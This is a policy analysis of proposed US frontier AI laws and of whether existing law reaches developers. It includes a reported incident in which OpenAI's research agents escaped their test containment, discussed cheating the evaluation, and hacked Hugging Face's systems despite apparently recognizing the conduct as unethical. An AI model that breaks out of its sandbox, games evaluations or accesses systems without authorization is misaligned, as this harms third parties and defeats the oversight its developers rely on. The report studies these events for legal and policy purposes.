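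The comparison is only partly fair, since OpenAI asks Congress to give CAISI more money, more authority and better staff pay. But if Congress set up the evaluations and then underfunded CAISI, the missed-deadline rule would favor the companies.

The Next Web argues more specifically that a well-funded laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list. If Congress made the list law, the large companies would change little, but a smaller one would have to build a compliance department. Anthropic's plan raises the same suspicion, because the company already publishes the kinds of safety framework, system card and risk report that the plan would require.

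Lehane replies that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, since the laboratories now govern themselves, and that the duties would never apply to startups. He also opposes using frontier safety rules to restrict open-weight models, which compete with his company's products. In his September post, he commits OpenAI to supporting serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". OpenAI's endorsement of bills it had earlier passed over is some evidence that it is keeping that commitment.

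Whether startups would be protected depends on the thresholds. Anthropic's proposal would exempt any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, so a startup would have to comply only once it was very large. Google's paper has no such test, so a small company that trained one model above 10^26 operations would become a FARO member with the same audits as Google. OpenAI gives no figures. Khan concludes that its promise to protect innovation can't be judged until Congress settles the threshold and who pays for compliance.

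Khan makes a stronger form of the charge, arguing that a neutral law resting on benchmarks that industry wrote is in effect an industry regime, and that this influence would outlast any particular statute. She also reads OpenAI's request for legal certainty when laboratories share safety information as a request for protection from antitrust law. Congress has granted such protection for exchanging technical signs of a cyberattack, but laboratories that also shared evaluation methods and best practices could end up coordinating when and how they release models, so she would keep any such protection narrow.

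The companies can fairly answer that much of the expertise is inside their laboratories, so a regulator that refused their help would write worse tests. That justifies consulting them, but not letting them choose what CAISI measures or how much of the result the public sees. Google's confidential audits and OpenAI's jointly developed methods would give the companies influence over both.

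## The case for binding safety standards set by government

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all stop short of a firm rule that a developer's safeguards must be adequate, which supporters of binding standards consider essential. These supporters want the government to define adequate safeguards, check the largest developers against that definition, and hold back models that fail. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, says that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

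Binding safety standards have supporters in both parties. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Senator Bernie Sanders, who would pause advanced AI development. They disagree about how much power the government needs, but their reasoning is similar.

### The argument and its opponents

The argument starts from the size of the possible harm, which Sanders compares to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central regulator but explains why AI harm could spread quickly. AI models are software, so people can copy them without limit and use them to overwhelm society's defenses. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies are circulating. Ball also expects any capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as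 much within a year or so.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says governments should leave hypothetical harms alone. Supporters of binding standards reply that waiting for proof of harm makes sense only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from.

The developer would bear only part of the harm. The rest would be what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before it finished testing, and that this added a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion. The expected harm to society is $2 billion, four times the gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million, and it would still expect to profit from the early release.

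People who would rely on existing law reject this step because they expect lawsuits to make companies pay for the harm they cause. In this example, though, the release is financially worthwhile for the company even if every victim sues and wins. Ball gives a less extreme case, in which people use AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day. If the law pursued only the fraudsters, taxpayers would fund the police response and the developer would have little reason to prevent the next wave, which he calls unjust.

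Supporters also argue that outsiders can't see the risk. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that a model may become dangerous during training and that its users usually won't be able to detect this. They add that the public now depends on the developers' own research to learn what the models can do. The leading laboratories mostly accept this point and offer to publish more. Publication does less to address competition. A laboratory that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful company has a reason to cut the tests short. A common rule would make its American rivals wait as well.

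Opponents apply the same reasoning to countries. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An American rule would not slow a Chinese laboratory. This is the hardest objection for supporters to answer, and their replies depend on diplomacy. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

Supporters conclude from these steps that safety duties must apply before release and that someone other than the developer must set them. The leading laboratories accept much of the reasoning but not all of the conclusion. OpenAI would leave the decision to release with the company, and Google would let an industry-funded body write the standards, subject to a federal agency. Ball agrees that developers should bear more of the costs they impose on others, but he doubts that a single government agency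 is the best way to make them do so.

### ARI's six conditions

Shortly before it published a full proposal in August 2026, ARI listed six conditions that any federal law on frontier AI should meet:

1. Developers may advise on safety standards, but they may not set them alone.
2. The standards are mandatory, and a government authority sets and enforces them.
3. Models undergo testing before release, developers publish the results, and testing continues afterward.
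4. The law lays down a fair procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases.
5. Independent examiners, at first from the government, verify that developers meet the standards.
6. Federal law displaces state law only if it meets the other conditions, and only on the specific function it covers.

ARI claimed that no law or proposal at the time required adequate safety practices. This is true of the three state laws and mostly true of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's plan. Blackburn's bill comes closest to an exception, because it would have the Federal Trade Commission set minimum reasonable safeguards.

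### ARI's August framework

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is the most detailed version of this position. Its proposed rules would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The rules would apply to models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

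Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. As under the state laws, the developer would describe its tests and the thresholds at which it must act. The regulator would then set minimum standards for every framework and raise them periodically. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, but could never lower the margin of safety.

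Under ARI's plan, federal examiners would check that a company follows its framework, as Illinois's auditors will, and also that the framework meets the government's standard. A company that fell short could face penalties. Private verifiers could later take over some of the checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, but the government would always decide whether the frameworks are adequate, whereas under the FRONTIER Act private organizations would decide that.

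The change would happen in three phases. At first the government would conduct every examination. Later a private verifier, chosen by the developer, would work alongside it on each risk. In the final phase the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while federal staff still did some of the work. The regulator would pay verifiers from a fund financed by developers' fees. Verifiers would face more liability as the government came to rely on them, whereas the FRONTIER Act would largely protect them from lawsuits from the start.

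ARI would also require developers to report every quarter on how far AI systems have taken over their own research, and to report any major change within four business days. The requirement is modeled on the financial reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would disclose the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of its results that humans review. Most of this information would stay confidential. The reports are meant to warn regulators if AI begins to improve faster than they can update their standards.

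In an emergency, a senior official could halt a model's development, internal use or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Judicial review would come much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, where a provisional order could go 45 days without review by a judge.

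Under another part of the blueprint, if the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute, with no time limit. A regulator could block a model for months this way without using its emergency power. Unless Congress added a deadline and an appeal, this clause could make the 72-hour limit nearly irrelevant.

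ARI also lets the regulator define "adequate." This keeps the law flexible, but its strictness would depend heavily on who runs the agency when it writes the first standards. The rule against lowering safety margins would stop a later administration from weakening strong standards, but it wouldn't help if the first standards were weak. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force lawmakers to examine how it had worked.

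### Bills and proposals from mildest to strictest

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is the mildest response to runaway AI agents. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish guidelines that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes as voluntary. Crowell & Moring reviewed most of the stronger proposals below on November 18.

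| Proposal | Main mechanism | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Duty of care to users; federal evaluation requirements before deployment | Not enacted |
| Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act | Federal process to test and verify models; ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls | Part of a framework released in July |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Prompt reports of serious safety and security incidents | Policy framework |
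| Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down; government can order a shutdown after some catastrophes | Lieu plans to push for it |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Ban on models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist | Planned, according to news reports |
| Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, federal approval and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Introduced in September |

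Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass lapses in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

A duty of care requires people to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a court usually decides afterward whether they did. According to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Blackburn's office, her bill would require AI developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Someone killed in an attack that another person planned with a chatbot is not a user, so the duty as summarized would not cover many of the most likely victims of a catastrophe. The bill partly fills this gap by letting private parties and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs. It would also require large frontier developers to adopt protocols for catastrophic risk and would displace state laws on that subject. Blackburn thus supports a form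 of preemption, a year after she led the vote against the moratorium.

Testing and reporting would give officials information before they have to act. Cantwell's list of reportable incidents includes loss of control, dangerous cyber capabilities and the failure of critical safeguards. The state laws count a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, so her approach could produce earlier warnings.

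Lieu's bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown, but only after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary intervene when the danger was imminent. A shutdown switch works only on a model that the developer controls. It wouldn't stop a stolen copy running on the thieves' computers, so Lieu's bill would need to be paired with security for model weights.

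Pre-release approval goes further because the developer must wait for the government. Blackburn's bill comes close to this with an Energy Department program that would evaluate advanced systems for loss of control and for use as weapons by adversaries. Developers could not deploy such a system until they had met the program's requirements, which include handing over information on request. But the bill's summary doesn't make a good test result a condition of release. If developers only had to cooperate with the testers, a company could release a model despite alarming results, as it could under OpenAI's plan.

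A bill from Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and obtain final approval before releasing them. Advanced development would stop until the department existed and had written its safety rules. The department could also order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or disable them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

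The scope of the permanent ban depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition could be read to cover products already on sale. The September 23 wording, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, is narrower. It covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

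The bill also bans "precursor" capabilities, which could affect existing models sooner. Roll Call reports that these include the ability to deceive humans and to help design weapons of mass destruction. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to break into secured systems, but as part of the definition of superintelligence. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face have already shown that ability. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it. But researchers would need a reliable way to remove a skill such as deception without ruining the model.

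Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting the danger but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. The Democratic victory improves its chance of a hearing, but Trump, who has promised to "encourage" superintelligence, could still veto it.

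The pause has a practical weakness because it would end only when a department that doesn't yet exist finished writing rules. Federal agencies often miss deadlines, as the Commerce Department did with its list of state AI laws. A president who disliked AI could delay the rules to prolong the pause, or one who disliked the bill could end it quickly by issuing weak rules.

### Principles and detailed rules

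Under any of these proposals, lawmakers have to decide how specific the law should be. A principle might require developers to take reasonable care that their models don't help people make biological weapons. A detailed rule might require them to run a particular test every three months and reach a set score. Companies can change how they comply with a principle as the technology changes, but they can't be sure in advance that a regulator will agree they have complied. A rule is easier to follow and enforce, but a model can pass the test and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't measure.

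The details of a computing threshold quickly become difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must count the computation it used to generate artificial training data, or count computation twice when a training run fails and has to restart. Reasonable regulators could answer differently, and a company near the threshold would have reason to prefer the answer that kept it below.

Ball also objects to vague obligations. In his private governance paper, he complains that risk assessments for companies that use AI add paperwork without making clear what responsible use is, and he would prefer quantitative, objective standards. ARI would combine the two approaches by having Congress set the kinds of risk and the broad subjects of disclosure, developers propose their own tests, and the regulator write the minimum standards. This division seems the most workable because Congress can't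 easily revise a statute each time a test becomes obsolete, though it depends heavily on the regulator's competence.

### Regulating models or the companies that build them

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for what they call entity-based regulation, in which a frontier AI law covers companies based on how much they spend, regardless of the size of their models. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

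Their main evidence against computing thresholds is OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 that reasons through a question before it answers. Such models perform better when they use more computing power to answer, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold. A threshold can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies start to exceed it.

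A law that regulates only models would also miss some dangers. A foreign government might steal a new training method that a developer had guarded poorly, or an insider might sabotage the company's safety systems. Many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Rules for the company could cover its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI. The government could also require reports at regular intervals, so it would not have to decide when an updated model counts as new.

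Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI to banking, where a failure of internal controls can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous after they ship, so regulators approve each one individually. The banking comparison is persuasive for security and for models that a company keeps updating. It is weaker for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall and which stays as capable whatever happens at the company afterward.

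Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to avoid such a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models built cheaply by firms behind the frontier, although they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

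In practice the two approaches overlap. The state laws, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's framework all use the size of a model to decide which developers to regulate, then impose duties on the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this combination as a sensible intermediate step. ARI's framework covers only developers that meet both its computing test and its spending test, so a small laboratory that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model would not be covered until the regulator changed the threshold.

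### Objections to a government standard

Critics say the science is too unsettled for binding standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the dangerous properties of AI as "murky and contested", citing disagreement over whether experiments that show models deceiving their developers predict real behavior. They also warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage companies from looking for them. ARI answers the second objection by promising that no developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and it expects the standards to improve as evidence accumulates.

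That reply is stronger for biological and cyber risks than for loss of control, which has no accepted test. Testers can check whether a model helps a novice with a known step in making a weapon, or whether it can break into a test network. A cautious regulator could start with binding standards for biological and cyber risks, and require only disclosure on loss of control until better tests exist. ARI's plan would instead apply binding standards to all five risks.

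The second common objection is that the government lacks the necessary expertise. Ball doesn't treat hiring as a problem unique to government, because by most accounts the American and British AI safety institutes have recruited well. ARI also thinks the government can develop the knowledge, but it may not have enough people to examine every developer continuously, so ARI leaves a role for private verifiers. ARI would also let the agency use special hiring and pay powers like those of a national laboratory.

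Funding and speed are harder problems. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support those controls, yet when he wrote in 2025 the office was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems. Congress could underfund an AI regulator too. ARI calls for dedicated funding but can't guarantee that Congress will provide it. Its blueprint also sets no deadline for examiners, so Congress would have to decide whether a model could go ahead if its examination ran late. OpenAI's plan for CAISI would allow that.

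The objection about political misuse deserves the most weight. Ball worries that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would lobby a central regulator to slow down AI products that compete with them. Regulated companies might also gain influence over the regulator because they know more than it does. A law limited to catastrophic risk would give a lawyers' association little basis for lobbying against a chatbot that drafts wills, since the chatbot doesn't threaten mass casualties. But the law's scope has to be narrow. Covering harmful manipulation, the fourth risk on ARI's list, would require officials to judge how AI influences public opinion, which invites political interference. Blackburn's bill goes further and would require regular evaluations of high-risk AI systems for bias, including bias based on political affiliation.

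ARI answers that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, and that named officials, criteria set in law and quick court review would constrain officials better. This is a good argument for putting emergency powers in a statute, but it doesn't settle who should write the everyday standards. Ball would give that job to private bodies.

### Ball's private alternative

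Ball asks why regulation should be a government monopoly when Americans usually distrust monopolies. He proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A frontier developer could choose to join one and submit to its oversight. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Developers that didn't join would remain under existing law.

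He expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than agencies, attract philanthropic money and win companies' trust. Trust matters because laboratories that share safety information with one another risk antitrust trouble, and they may not want to give commercial secrets to a regulator that could use them in an enforcement case. Competition among the bodies would also let lawmakers compare approaches before choosing one.

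Competition among supervisors could also reward leniency, since developers have a reason to choose the easiest one. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but much would depend on how strictly the government oversaw the supervising bodies. ARI would address this danger by assigning some verifiers and limiting how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer. An optional system also leaves out the developer that most needs supervision if that company would rather risk lawsuits.

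The two proposals differ most on liability. If a customer used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, Ball's plan would generally stop the patients from suing the developer, even if better safeguards would have prevented the attack. ARI would let such suits proceed whatever the examiners had found. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, so a developer whose model escaped control and attacked the hospital would apparently remain liable. How many developers would seek certification under his plan depends on how likely they are to lose such lawsuits now.

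## Does existing law reach what frontier developers do?

Ball's plan would reward developers with protection from lawsuits, which is worth little unless they would otherwise lose some of those lawsuits. The best test of existing law so far is an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion was clear, the victim is known, and OpenAI published a report on it. If existing law can deal with a model that escapes its developer's control, it should be able to deal with this case.

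### The attack and the laws that might apply

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes a lawsuit over an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most of what follows is the plaintiff's account, which draws heavily on OpenAI's own report. OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model could hack, and had switched off the filters that keep its public models from risky cyber work. It meant to cut the agents off from the internet, apart from one internal tool. By May 26 some agents had got out through that tool, and on June 26 they took control of it. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. On July 10 and 11 agents used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several of its computer clusters. About 700 agents took part.

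The agents chose the target themselves. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat on the evaluation, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

| Body of law | Who could act | What they must prove | Remedy | Known action over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Justice Department; victims who lost at least $5,000 | Intentional access without authorization | Prison and fines; damages and injunctions | None |
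| California computer crime law | Prosecutors; the computers' owner; others through the Unfair Competition Law | Knowingly accessing a system, or causing access, without permission | Criminal penalties; damages for the owner; injunctions | Nonprofit's suit of September 29 |
| Negligence | Hugging Face; people whose data the agents exposed | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation, a loss that courts compensate | Damages | None |
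| Product liability | People a product injured | A defect in a product the company supplied, and injury from it | Damages | None |
| Contract | Parties to the agreement | Agreement, breach, loss | Damages, within any cap in the contract | None |
| FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive practice | Orders; penalties mainly for breaking them | Wider investigation, confirmed September 30 |
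| State consumer protection law | Attorneys general; consumers in many states | Unfair or deceptive conduct in trade | Injunctions, civil penalties | Florida cites the attack in an existing suit |

### Whose intent counts when an agent breaks in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, punishes anyone who "intentionally" gets into a computer without authorization. A program isn't a person under the act, so a prosecutor would need a human being who intended the access. A company is normally liable for what its employees do on the job. OpenAI's engineers had told the agents to solve a hacking exercise. If an engineer had instead told them to break into Hugging Face, the engineer and probably the company would be guilty.

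The closest older case is that of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the internet in 1988. It spread faster than he expected and crashed many computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access, not the damage. The ruling helps a prosecutor less than it seems to, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI tried to contain its agents, though it did so poorly.

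Hugging Face could bring its own civil suit under the act, but Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software. A claim that OpenAI merely built its agents or test environment carelessly would therefore probably fail under this statute.

The only known suit over the attack relies on state law instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. The California statute also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed, which fits a developer better than the federal wording. LASST also cites a second California law, in force since January 1, 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

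That second law removes a defense, but it doesn't establish what a defendant knew. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a judge could hold OpenAI responsible for its agents and still ask what the company knew. LASST argues that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Willful blindness generally means that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

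The decision to resume testing on July 7 matters most here. LASST argues that OpenAI already knew its agents "were running amok", in the words of Atkins (2026), *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It could argue that it knew some agents had escaped but not that they would attack another company, and a judge might well accept that distinction.

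LASST also alleges that the agents acted "knowingly". The complaint cites a report by the research nonprofit METR, according to which some agents' reasoning showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If a court treated the agents like employees, that reasoning would be close to a confession. But no settled doctrine attributes a program's reasoning to a company as its state of mind, and judges may be reluctant to do so for the first time under a criminal statute.

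LASST has a separate problem because it was not itself hacked. California's computer crime law lets the owner of the computers sue, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to rely on violations of other laws if it has lost money or property itself. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. That may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time resisting an insurer's policy, as long as the time wasn't spent preparing for the lawsuit.

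The Unfair Competition Law gives private plaintiffs no damages, and LASST asks instead for an injunction. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Breaking the order would put OpenAI in contempt of court, a real threat. However, the computer access clause repeats the word "knowingly", so after another escape the parties would argue again about what OpenAI knew.

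Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, indicated that it would not sue. Nvidia, which had agreed to buy Hugging Face, sells chips to AI developers. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Whatever those reasons were, private enforcement depends on a victim willing to sue, and companies that do business with a frontier developer often aren't.

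### Carelessness, defective products and broken contracts

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and caused it a loss. California imposes a general duty of ordinary care, and the complaint's timeline is good evidence of a breach. Agents had already escaped, OpenAI knew at least that they had compromised the tool, and it resumed the tests two days after taking the tool offline. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure hacking ability with the filters on, but that would explain only why the filters were off, not why the enclosure failed to contain the agents.

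Recovering the loss would be harder, because American courts usually don't compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases without injury, property damage, or a special relationship between the parties. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face spent money investigating and repairing its systems, and it would have to argue that the agents had damaged its property. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly to blame for the leaked credentials, which might reduce any award. The rule on financial losses would not block a claim over a death or an injury.

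Product liability lets injured people sue over a defect in a product, sometimes without proving carelessness. It generally requires the company to have sold or otherwise supplied the product. The model that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research model, so product liability probably does not cover the attack. The same would be true of an accident involving any model that a laboratory uses only for its own work, as the most capable models are used in their first months.

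Contract law reaches even less. Hugging Face's terms of service bind its users, possibly including OpenAI, but agents that logged in with someone else's credentials were not really using OpenAI's account. Contracts matter more between a developer and its business customers, who can bargain for security promises and compensation, but outsiders injured by a model have no contract with its developer.

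### The FTC's authority and its investigation

The FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices in commerce, without proving intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

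A deception case against a laboratory would depend on what it had told the public, such as a claim that it keeps dangerous tests contained. An unfairness case could target the conduct itself. The FTC has long treated careless data security as unfair, and a federal appeals court accepted that theory in 2015. Those cases mostly protected a company's own customers. People who store data with Hugging Face did not choose to deal with OpenAI, so an injury caused by OpenAI is arguably even harder for them to avoid.

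The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation in the summer. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said the agency took its early steps before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times story. That person expected the agency to examine harm from rogue AI systems, send the companies formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives. As of October 1, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

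Those demands may be the agency's most useful power, because they can reach internal records that no plaintiff has seen. Its remedies are weaker. A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually receives an order and pays a civil penalty only if it breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order requiring the laboratory company LabMD to run a "reasonable" data security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An FTC order requiring "adequate" AI safeguards would probably meet the same objection. The agency would have to specify the safeguards, and no federal standard yet defines them.

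The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks responsibility is simple to assign. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said in September, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He is right about a fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails, but his argument doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, where the tool did something nobody had told it to do.

The FTC and the Justice Department also choose their cases under a president who has promised only to "encourage AI". Trump added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". By his own account, then, enforcement is a power to use only if needed, and the next president could use it much more or much less.

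### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have moved faster. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, using the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act and common law. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly released an unsafe product that facilitates self-harm and violence. OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The October suits by eight other attorneys general use similar statutes.

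The defendants moved Florida's case to federal court, but a judge there returned it to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling settled only which court hears the case, but it means Florida's own judges will interpret the state's consumer law and decide on remedies.

On September 28 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. His motion cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents targeted federal government websites and RubyGems, a service for programmers. Uthmeier also uses the company's own statements against it, writing that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Altman had just endorsed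 a slower pace of development.

Of all the actions so far, this motion comes closest to asking a court to do a regulator's job. The legal claim is about misleading and endangering Floridians, and courts usually limit an injunction to what will stop the unlawful conduct. An order against false advertising follows easily from that claim, but it is harder to justify an order about how a company in San Francisco trains its next model. A county judge would also have to decide which guardrails are adequate and who is independent enough to check them.

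### The chatbot-death lawsuits

Existing law plays a larger part in the suits over deaths linked to chatbots. The Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation group, helped bring the first of them, against the company Character.AI. In one, a Florida mother argued that the company's app had drawn her 14-year-old son into a dependent relationship before he killed himself. The defendants argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech.

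In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the mother's claims go forward. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The ruling applied long-established product liability law to a new kind of product, but it came from one trial judge at an early stage. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the family and several others, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

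The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. According to MLex, a legal news service, they claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition. OpenAI answered that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. The case will depend largely on causation, which is difficult to prove in any suicide case because the law has traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act. The conversations survive as evidence, which helps the parents.

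Suits over attacks on other people are closer to the catastrophes that frontier laws address. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, arguing that warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT could have prevented it. Florida's suit also concerns a shooting at Florida State University, for which OpenAI says ChatGPT "is not responsible". A possible precedent is the California Supreme Court's 1976 ruling that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Extending that duty to a company with an enormous number of users would be a large step, because a therapist has only a few patients and is trained to judge them.

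If British Columbia won, developers would have strong reason to watch for users who plan violence. But British Columbia's argument depends on the company having been able to see the conversations. A developer can't watch people who run a stolen copy of its model or one whose weights it published.

### Before anyone is hurt

Suppose an AI developer's own tests show that its next model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the developer plans to release the model in two weeks with a filter that testers can get around. Making such a virus as a weapon is a crime, and so is deliberately helping someone do it, but releasing a product that might help is not clearly a crime.

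A private plaintiff would struggle to get into federal court, which requires an injury that has happened or is imminent. The FTC is better placed because its unfairness power covers practices "likely to cause" injury, and it can ask a judge to stop a company that is about to break the law. But it would first have to know about the tests. No general federal rule requires a laboratory to hand over such results before releasing a model, and the FTC's formal demands take months. The agency would then have to persuade a judge that the likely harm outweighed the model's benefits, with no legal standard for how much risk is too much.

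Some plaintiffs have made broader requests. One, Hunt, asked a federal court to bar OpenAI's products from Hawaii. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* sets out the theory that OpenAI's systems are defective products. Granting Hunt's request would mean banning a general-purpose service because of what it might do to one plaintiff, which judges avoid doing.

Supporters of existing law can still rely on the threat of later liability. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* states, "No law has an AI exemption." But the threat deters a company only to the extent that it can pay and its managers believe a disaster could happen.

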